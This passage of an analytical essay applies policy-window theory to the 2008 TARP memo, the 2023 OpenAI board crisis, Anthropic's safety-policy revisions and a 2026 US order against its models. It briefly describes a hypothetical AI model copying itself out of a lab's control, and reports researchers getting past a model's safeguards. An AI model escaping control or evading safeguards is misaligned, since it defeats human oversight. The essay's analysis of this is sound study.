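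Kashkari told Marketplace that the memo was ten pages long, with "No details just concepts". The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who obtained a copy, says it was presented to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, on 15 April. According to Sorkin's note in *Treasury's Secret 'Break The Glass' Plan* (2013), the memo listed both advantages and drawbacks of buying assets. Unless the government added another programme, homeowners would get nothing, and banks might not resume lending.

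Paulson and Bernanke found the options reasonable but shelved the memo. The economy was still growing, and Congress had just passed tax rebates. Jester and colleagues add that a refusal from Congress might have set off the collapse. Swagel thought legislators would agree only once Paulson and Bernanke could tell them that the financial system was close to failing, and by then it might be too late.

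So there was very little softening up of the people who would have to vote. The Treasury's lawyers and economists could prepare in private, as Schlei had in 1962, but Paulson would eventually have to persuade Congress, and most of its 535 members had never heard of the plan.

### What happened to proposals from outside

On 7 March, a week before Bear Stearns collapsed, Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist and then president of the National Bureau of Economic Research, proposed in the *Wall Street Journal* that the government offer every homeowner a loan to pay down part of their mortgage. Borrowers whose house was worth less than their mortgage could escape the mortgage by giving up the house, but they would still owe this loan, because the government would collect it like unpaid tax, even after a bankruptcy. With smaller mortgages, fewer people would owe more on them than their house was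 worth, so fewer would abandon their homes and push prices down further.

Swagel calls this the one truly new proposal the Treasury heard in early 2008. His colleagues took it seriously enough to check how well the tax authorities collected on such claims, because the collection rate would determine the programme's cost. They set it aside because Congress was reluctant to spend money on struggling borrowers and even more reluctant to fund a huge programme for people who were still managing to pay.

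That explanation is incomplete, because none of the four options in the April memo had any prospect in Congress either. The proposals may have fared differently because they had different purposes. Feldstein's loans were meant to prevent future defaults, so Congress had to adopt them before most people saw a crisis, whereas the Treasury could hold an emergency measure until legislators were frightened. By September, when banks were failing within days, a programme to slow the fall in house prices addressed the wrong part of the problem.

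Being inside the Treasury probably helped as well. In October 2007 two of its economists, Ted Gayer and John Worth, designed a subsidy for lenders who cut interest rates for struggling borrowers. Their proposal also failed at first for lack of political support, as the Bush administration wouldn't spend public money on it, but the Obama administration announced a refined version in March 2009.

Other outside proposals needed powers the government lacked. Zingales wanted to convert banks' debts into shares, which required a change in bankruptcy law, and the previous major change had taken years of debate. Swagel says academics who write that the government should "force" banks to do something should cite the law that allows it. Zingales replied that economists should recommend the right measure anyway, because political limits can change, and that pressure from the profession had helped change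 Paulson's mind about buying bank shares. Swagel agrees that academics' support for that option was useful, though it was already on the Treasury's list.

### From Lehman to the bank shares

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday 15 September. The next day the Fed agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. A large money market fund, which savers had treated as nearly as safe as a bank account, then reported that its shares were worth less than the $1 investors had paid for each. Investors took about $200 billion out of such funds in two weeks. These funds were important buyers of companies' short-term debt, and some large industrial firms told the Treasury that they could no longer borrow.

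On Wednesday 17 September Paulson told his staff that any policy had to be simple, overwhelming in scale and explicitly endorsed by Congress. He would not ask the Fed to carry out a mass bank rescue, or reinterpret a recent housing law to use $300 billion authorised for another purpose. Treasury and Fed officials worked late into the night on options that Swagel describes as familiar from the spring.

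Paulson and Bernanke met congressional leaders on the evening of Thursday 18 September and asked for authority to buy illiquid assets. On Saturday the Treasury sent a bill asking for $700 billion. Kashkari told Marketplace that officials wanted as much as they could get, because they had repeatedly underestimated the crisis, and that $700 billion was what Paulson judged Congress would accept.

Negotiators reached a deal with the leaders of both parties on 27 September, but the House of Representatives rejected it two days later by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day. Members had reported that voters' calls ran 99 to one against the bill, and Kashkari recalled that the calls were closer to evenly split after the market fell. Zingales called the rejection a high point of American democracy because Congress had refused to sign a blank cheque. The House passed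 an amended bill on 3 October by 263 to 171. The law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

Markets kept falling. Before leaving for the weekend, Paulson asked his team how soon they could buy assets and told them to find a way to put equity into the banks. Officials wrote the terms between Thursday 9 and Monday 13 October. That Monday, Paulson and Bernanke presented the terms to the heads of the nine largest banks, who accepted. The Treasury announced the $250 billion programme the next day.

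The case therefore had two decision windows. Congress controlled the first, which closed on 3 October. In the second, Paulson, Bernanke and a few colleagues chose what to buy within ten days, without another vote.

### Why the preferred plan gave way

Paulson had favoured buying assets partly because he disliked anything that resembled nationalisation. He also expected that announcing a large fund would raise the price of mortgage securities, which would strengthen every bank that held them.

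The planned auctions would have been too slow. Jester and colleagues counted more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage-backed security, each with its own pool of loans, and advisers expected even small test auctions to take until December. Swagel thought purchases might then run at $5 billion to $10 billion a month and that the programme needed at least $200 billion to make a difference. At that pace, buying $200 billion of securities would have taken 20 to 40 months.

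Buying shares also added far more capital per dollar spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank values a security at $60 in its accounts and the Treasury buys it for $65. The bank has swapped a doubtful asset for cash, but its capital has risen by only $5. If the Treasury instead spends the $65 on new shares in the bank, capital rises by $65. Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, so $250 billion could support $2 trillion to $3 trillion.

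Critics of the original plan concluded that it could work only if the Treasury deliberately overpaid. Swagel argued instead that the promise of purchases would raise market prices, so the Treasury could pay the new market price and still leave banks better off than before the announcement. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on markets believing that purchases on a useful scale would come soon, which the auction timetable made doubtful.

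The terms were simple enough to apply to any bank. The Treasury would buy preferred shares, which pay a set dividend and normally carry no vote, worth up to 3 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The dividend was 5 per cent for five years and 9 per cent afterwards, to encourage banks to repay. The government had no legal power to make a healthy bank accept, so it made the offer attractive.

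Work on the auctions continued for another two weeks, and on 26 October the team returned from New York believing the auctions were feasible. Paulson cancelled them that evening. Congress had released only the first half of the $700 billion, the bank shares would take $250 billion of that half, and he wanted to keep the rest for further failures.

### The second definition of "troubled assets"

The Treasury could switch to buying bank shares because they clearly fit the Act's second definition of troubled assets. The first definition covered mortgages and securities based on them. The second covered "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the Secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, judged necessary for financial stability.

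Swagel argues that even the September bill would have allowed share purchases, since a share in a company that makes mortgages could count as a "mortgage-related" asset. That reading is strained, and the second definition made it unnecessary. At least some officials, including Jester and colleagues, had doubts about relying only on asset purchases, so they thought it important that the law give the Treasury broad authority. Outsiders could also see that the wording allowed share purchases. Soon after the Act passed, Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work* (2008) advised the Treasury on which banks should be eligible for them.

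Whether Congress understood what it was authorising is less clear. Swagel insists that Paulson intended to buy assets and that the plan was no "bait-and-switch". He also says that no House Republicans would have voted for a proposal to buy into the banks, and that Democrats would not have passed one alone. But Jester and colleagues write that during negotiations after the first House vote, Paulson agreed that share purchases would probably be needed and told President George W. Bush so. If that sequence is right, the original request was sincere, but by the final vote Paulson already expected to do something that many of those voting for the bill would have opposed.

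The Treasury lost trust because of the switch. By early November officials doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money, and Swagel writes that they could not again ask for funds for one purpose and spend them on another.

Still, the combination of a list and a broad power outlasted the plan that Paulson preferred. The second definition probably saved him from having to return to a hostile Congress in the middle of a panic, and the power was easier to use quickly because he and Bernanke already knew of an alternative. In November, the Treasury, the Fed and the federal deposit insurer used a version of the insurance option to guarantee a $306 billion pool of assets at Citigroup. The Treasury later used TARP money for car manufacturers too, which nobody had in mind in April.

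### The memo was not the bill

Officials drafted the September bill after Lehman and AIG failed, according to a timeline that Swagel reproduces from Kashkari's 2009 testimony to Congress. Later accounts tend to conflate the bill with the April memo. McCormick (2023), in *Break the Glass*, writes that the memo "formed the bones" of TARP, which is a fair description of the policy options but not of the legislative text.

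| Document | Date | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the Glass memo | April 2008 | Four options and a fund of $500 billion | Legal wording, prices, terms |
| Treasury's bill | 20 September | A request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets | Almost all terms of purchase |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | 3 October | Oversight, release of the money in stages, two definitions of troubled assets | Which assets to buy and how |
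| Terms for bank shares | 9–13 October | Type of share, dividend, limit per bank | Which of the smaller banks would take part |

The ten-page memo compared several measures for a few officials. In the three-page bill, the Treasury asked Congress for one power. The bill would also have barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's decisions, which caused an uproar and led Congress to add several layers of oversight. Swagel says the Treasury meant the bill as a starting point, but he regrets its brevity.

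Confusing the two documents also affects judgements of how well the Treasury prepared. Zingales complained that officials had produced only the three-page bill in the six months after Bear Stearns collapsed. They had also written the memo, but his complaint is still partly right, because the memo contained nothing that Congress could vote on or a bank could sign.

### Did the crisis leave any other answer?

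The memo may have mattered very little. Any competent finance ministry would have thought of these measures in September. Sweden had put new capital into its banks in the early 1990s, and seven European countries were taking over failing institutions in the days after the Act passed. The April list also lacked an important part of the October package, a federal guarantee of new bank debt, which Wall Street economists had suggested to the Treasury. Lending between banks became cheaper after 13 October, but Zingales pointed out that either the share purchases or the guarantee could explain most of the change.

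The stronger claim, that the crisis left only one possible response, is harder to defend. On 18 September officials chose to buy assets, and less than four weeks later the same officials chose to buy shares. Paulson could also have stayed with smaller measures, such as guarantees for money market funds and more lending by the Fed, though Swagel doubts that these would have prevented the panic.

Even the nature of the problem was open to dispute, which is close to what Kingdon meant by ambiguity. Hennessey and Lazear (2013), who were senior economic advisers in the White House, contrast two theories in *Observations on the Financial Crisis*. If banks are like dominoes, rescuing the first prevents the others from falling. If they are like popcorn kernels in a hot pan, removing one does nothing for the rest, so the government has to deal with the heat. For six months officials had rescued or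 closed firms one at a time, which fits the domino theory. Hennessey and Lazear think 2008 was mostly popcorn, which favours a programme for the whole system.

The memo most plausibly helped on the night of 17 September. Staff had about a day between Paulson's instructions and the meeting with congressional leaders, and the memo let them start from options that Paulson and Bernanke had both approved in April. They would surely have found similar options without it, but the Treasury and the Fed might not have already agreed on them. The evidence for this comes mainly from one of the memo's two authors. The other, Kashkari, makes more modest claims about its effect.

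The case supports Kingdon more weakly than the Cuban quarantine does. The Break the Glass memo included the idea of buying bank shares, but not the type of share, the dividend or the limit for each bank.

Stulz blames officials for the lack of detail. He would forgive much of what they did after Lehman failed, but thinks they should have had detailed plans from August 2007, when lending between banks first seized up. Zingales asked what people would say about a hurricane plan that took two months to start working. Kashkari's recollections partly support them. He expected to need about a dozen people to run TARP, but within six months the Treasury had hired 140.

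Some of the extra detail would not have been useful, though. Congress insisted that banks selling assets also give the government warrants, which are rights to buy their shares later at a set price. Each auction bid would then have covered both a mortgage security and a stake in the bank selling it, so an auction design finished in April would have needed reworking. The Treasury had also prepared a version of the share purchases in which it would match private investors' money. By October there were hardly any private investors to match, and officials had to write new terms in four days.

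## Decisions inside AI companies: OpenAI's board in 2023 and Anthropic's safety policy in 2026

Unlike Paulson, who could not spend any money until Congress agreed, the directors of a private company often need no one else's agreement, at least on paper. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of Tuesday 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

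### What OpenAI's directors had prepared

OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary could earn a limited return but did not elect the directors, and its operating agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board chose its own members and could remove the chief executive by majority vote. The directors could also appeal to OpenAI's 2018 charter, which put the company's duty to humanity first. The charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

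Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year beforehand. He had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023 and nobody replaced them, so four votes became enough. Sutskever also wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. This mostly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since Sutskever prepared a case, waited for the board's membership to change, and then acted.

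The directors had prepared much less for what would follow. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had agreed the evening before they fired Altman to serve as interim chief executive, but by Sunday she was working to bring him back. According to press reports, the directors asked Dario Amodei, head of the rival lab Anthropic, about taking over and merging the two companies, and he declined. Late on Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the company's third chief executive in three days.

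The directors said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no example, and employees who asked for one over the weekend learned little more. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion and had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had given key partners no notice and had not expected to destabilise the company.

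The charter was therefore little help to the directors. It could have justified putting safety ahead of profit, but they did not claim to be doing that. According to the letter that employees later signed, the directors told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That may be a defensible reading of the charter, but it was unlikely to persuade employees.

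The directors had a reason for telling so few people. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had suspected anything. If she was right, consulting Microsoft or senior staff might have ended the attempt before the vote. But the need for secrecy does not explain why the directors had no fuller statement, with evidence, to publish afterward.

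### Microsoft and the staff letter

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. Other investors pressed for his return, and some explored legal action. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

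On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new AI research group. Brockman had resigned after the directors removed him as chairman on Friday. Employees then said in an open letter that they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 people had signed by Monday morning, and soon afterwards more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had, including Sutskever.

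Microsoft's offer made this threat believable. Employees who resign in protest normally lose their salaries, and a research team that scatters can't easily continue its work. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured everyone at OpenAI of a job, so employees could leave together with little risk of either problem. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

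The settlement of 21 November included some concessions to the four directors who had removed Altman. Altman and Brockman lost their seats on the board, Altman accepted an investigation, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the four, stayed on as a director. Bret Taylor, whom the staff letter had suggested as a new director, became chairman. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

On Friday four directors appeared to be making the decision, but by Monday the deciding group included Altman, Microsoft and most of the staff, who had no formal say but whose cooperation the company needed. Kennedy's lawyers had considered whose consent he would need after he acted, but OpenAI's directors seem to have given little thought to whose consent they would need.

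Slow changes in the board's membership opened a policy window for the directors, and they used it. The employees and Microsoft then had a window of about four days. Their demand to reinstate Altman had a practical advantage over anything the directors could offer. It required no new plan, because everybody already knew how the company worked with him in charge. Advocates of a new measure rarely have that advantage, and a single case can't show whether better preparation by the directors would have overcome it.

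### How Anthropic's policy worked

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months before the OpenAI crisis. It was an early example of a frontier safety policy, in which a lab publishes rules for what it will do when its models reach specified levels of danger. Anthropic therefore had a prepared proposal that it would itself have to follow.

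Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of "if-then" commitments. Under the versions in force until February 2026, they worked roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic tested its models at set intervals. From October 2024, it required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training.
2. It compared the results with capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.
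3. If it could not make a good case that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, it had to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

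Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the relevant risk was low. The main result was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous material. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by the employee who led the 2026 rewrite, says that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse in these areas without something like the policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and outside companies that host the models had to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy made clear that the company's leaders had already decided to prioritize this work.

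This is the judgement of an insider, who also doubts in the same essay whether the result was worth all the effort. Still, in this account the prepared proposal worked as its designers intended. When the test results came back, staff already had an agreed goal and could work on how to meet it.

The rule's obvious weakness was that the company could rewrite it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object.

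### The threshold that opened no window

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would influence other labs and governments as well as its own conduct. If a model reached one, the company would install safeguards and use its test results to persuade the others to act. It expected that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and that by then the world would see the danger clearly. In Kingdon's terms, it expected a policy window to open each time a model reached a threshold.

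The thresholds did not have that effect. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. More than nine months after applying ASL-3, the company had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to the lead drafter.

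A threshold may therefore guide a company's staff well but do little to alert anyone else. Employees can take precautions when they can't rule out a danger, but legislators usually want to know that the danger exists, and a company that says "we are no longer sure" gives them little to act on. Birkland found that even shocking events do not automatically open policy windows, which suggests that an inconclusive test result is even less likely to open one.

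### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following ... unilaterally". The new version drops the commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, leaving narrower promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic initially defined as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

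| Situation | Commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
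| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several labs are level and at least one is careless | None to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other rows. It describes the situation in which people worried about a race would most want somebody to stop.

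The revision added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. But if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve explicitly. The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments.

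The company issued four more versions of the policy between April and July. Anthropic (2026) says on its page of updates that the April wording makes clear the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover. It also narrows the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady.

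A company can update a rule much faster than a legislature can. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy lasted 13 months, while versions 3.0 to 3.4 all appeared within five months. Fast updates avoid the problem of laws becoming outdated before they pass, but outsiders can't rely on a rule that may change before the event it was written for.

### The company's reasons and the critics' reply

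Anthropic argues that one lab's pause could make the world less safe. If cautious developers stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and those that stopped could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

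Some of the safeguards also looked impossible, because the higher levels seemed to require protecting models from theft by states. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says the strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The lead drafter writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, while meeting the security requirements might have meant pausing for several years.

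Another reason the essay gives is that the old rule interfered with honest assessment, which I would not have expected from the company's announcement alone.

Staff knew that if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop, with little visible benefit to the public. The lead drafter felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though according to the essay, this did not lead Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

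The drafter had argued for the change for about a year and says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. METR, an organisation that helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, had proposed an escape clause under which a company could continue despite unacceptable risks from its rivals, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic could have waited and used such a clause in public, but the drafter feared that nobody would react, because the evidence would still be ambiguous, and that other labs would learn that they could drop commitments once they became inconvenient.

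GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes Anthropic's promise before the 2026 revision as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by labs as worthless. Heidy Khlaaf, by contrast, argues in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that present systems cause.

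If a rule puts pressure on staff to misjudge the evidence, removing the penalty may produce franker reports, but the pressure is also a reason to let somebody outside the company judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic partly accepts this, saying it would be best for third parties to govern all frontier developers. Until that arrangement exists, Anthropic's executives still make most of the decisions.

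The dispute returned in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement on 18 November, the day before the shares went on sale. The centre, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, led the effort. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories.

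Anthropic announced the February revision with a long explanation of what it was giving up, so "quietly" is a poor description. The charge of racing is harder to answer, because Anthropic's defence depends on the claim that its presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

The share sale was a scheduled window, like an election, and the organisers used it to get attention, but they had no specific measure to put before investors or directors. The range of signatories may help explain why. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed. People with such different views could agree on a criticism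 much more easily than on a remedy. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion.

By contrast, no crisis forced the February revision. Its main advocate spent about a year persuading a small number of colleagues, which resembled softening up on a very small scale. The window was open to people inside the company, who dropped the old commitment before a model reached the threshold that would have tested it.

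### Holding back Mythos

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The timing proves little about the revision, because it had been under discussion for much longer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, something it had not done before. The review tested whether the model might damage the company's own systems.

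Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make its model Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a similar tool.

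No written threshold required Anthropic to limit access to the model, and a footnote in the system card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy's thresholds concerned chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks from the model to be low. The company based the decision on its judgement about cyberattacks, for which its main safety policy had no threshold.

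The remedy had precedents, though. Security researchers have long told software makers about flaws before publishing them, and OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for a tiered system in which it would vet partners for trustworthiness and beneficial use, then adjust safeguards for them. It designed that system mainly with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in mind. Kingdon would expect people to attach a ready solution to a new problem in this way, but the published documents do not show whether those who decided in 2026 drew on the earlier plan.

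The written policy also left room for argument about disclosure. It required Anthropic to discuss the risks when it publicly deployed a much more capable model, but did not clearly say whether giving partners access counted as public deployment. *Project Glasswing* says that many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a critical post, argues that this access was public deployment, so the discussion came late. The policy's separate 30-day deadline for internal models ran from the date Anthropic determined that a model fell within the rule, which gave the company some control over when the 30 days began.

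A window opened here, mainly for software defenders and the Anthropic staff developing cyber safeguards. Anthropic decided who could take part. It intended the limits to be temporary and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. Anthropic then released a next-generation model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without some of those safeguards. The US government took action against both in June. In October, Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access for security professionals.

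### What the policies leave out

Both companies had rules about who could decide, but those rules barely covered how other organisations should respond if things went wrong. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' policies generally share this fault. They concentrate on preventing harm through tests, usage limits and release conditions, and include little about how labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed.

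Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a lab's control but fails to improve itself further. The model might not cross another threshold, and it would no longer be on the lab's computers. The lab might need a cloud provider to shut down machines and a government to warn other operators, but existing policies contain no trigger or procedure for this case. The people involved would be discussing what to do for the first time, or without knowing how the others were reasoning.

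Other fields settle some of this beforehand. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials do not have to argue over terms in an emergency. Mengesha concedes that AI is harder to fit into such a system because its harms are less clearly defined. Uncertainty about a threshold also discourages cooperation. In experiments on climate catastrophes, players who did not know the threshold for catastrophe contributed much less to avoiding it, even when they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Anthropic's difficulty with ambiguous biology tests looks similar.

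The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. An organisation could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

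This proposal is untested, but it would address a weakness in Anthropic's revised policy. The company promises to delay in some circumstances if it has strong evidence about its competitors' safety measures, but it may currently have no way to get that evidence. Comparable filings could supply some of it. A registry would be less useful against dangers missing from the library, and a company could still rewrite its plan unless the bond made that expensive.

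Mengesha also explains why companies might resist. Vague plans leave them free to bargain with regulators and rivals, and a written trigger limits what managers can do later. Before November 2023, a joint exercise on the sudden removal of OpenAI's chief executive would probably have revealed that Microsoft could hire the staff. But the directors would also have had to discuss with Microsoft the plan they most wanted to keep secret.

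## The US order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. By that night nobody could use either model. The department withdrew the order after 18 days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Anthropic had made a similar decision itself in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public.

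### From the release to the order

Before the release on 9 June, Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The think tank CEPA notes that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

But relations were poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

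A second dispute was over who could use Mythos abroad. Herrera and Nolan report that officials approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House first threatened export controls over this episode, about two weeks before it used them. By the time Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls.

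Amazon's researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously scheduled call about an unrelated matter. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and he did so the same day.

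Most of the evidence about the next day comes from unnamed people on the government's side or Anthropic's. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published in Politico, reconstructs it mainly from officials' accounts. Axios got several of the exact times from Anthropic's side.

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
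| Morning | Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, cyber director Sean Cairncross and others meet, with Bessent joining remotely | Officials |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | A person close to Anthropic |
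| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

By this timeline, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the letter came almost three hours later, so officials kept talking past their own limit. Some later summaries, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), apply the 90-minute deadline to the written order, which makes the afternoon's events seem more abrupt than they probably were.

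### Two accounts of the afternoon

Officials say they tried hard to avoid the order. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen of them, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. One official described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Politico reporting quoted by IAPP. Fortune (2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. It also cites David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has often clashed with Anthropic. Sacks says that Amodei refused to act, that the government issued the order reluctantly, and that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with it.

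Anthropic disputes much of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It called the flaw narrow and said the software weaknesses that Amazon's researchers had found with it were minor, already known and possible to find with other public models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic never refused to resolve the problem.

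The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. More than five hours passed between noon and the letter, so officials could well have spent hours asking. However, one official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday, which is hard to explain if officials first asked for Amodei around noon, unless other Anthropic staff took the earlier calls. As for the missing details, Anthropic had already heard about the flaw from Amazon, and by evening it had reviewed a report that it took to be the basis of the order. It still seems to have lacked the officials' reason for thinking this particular finding so serious.

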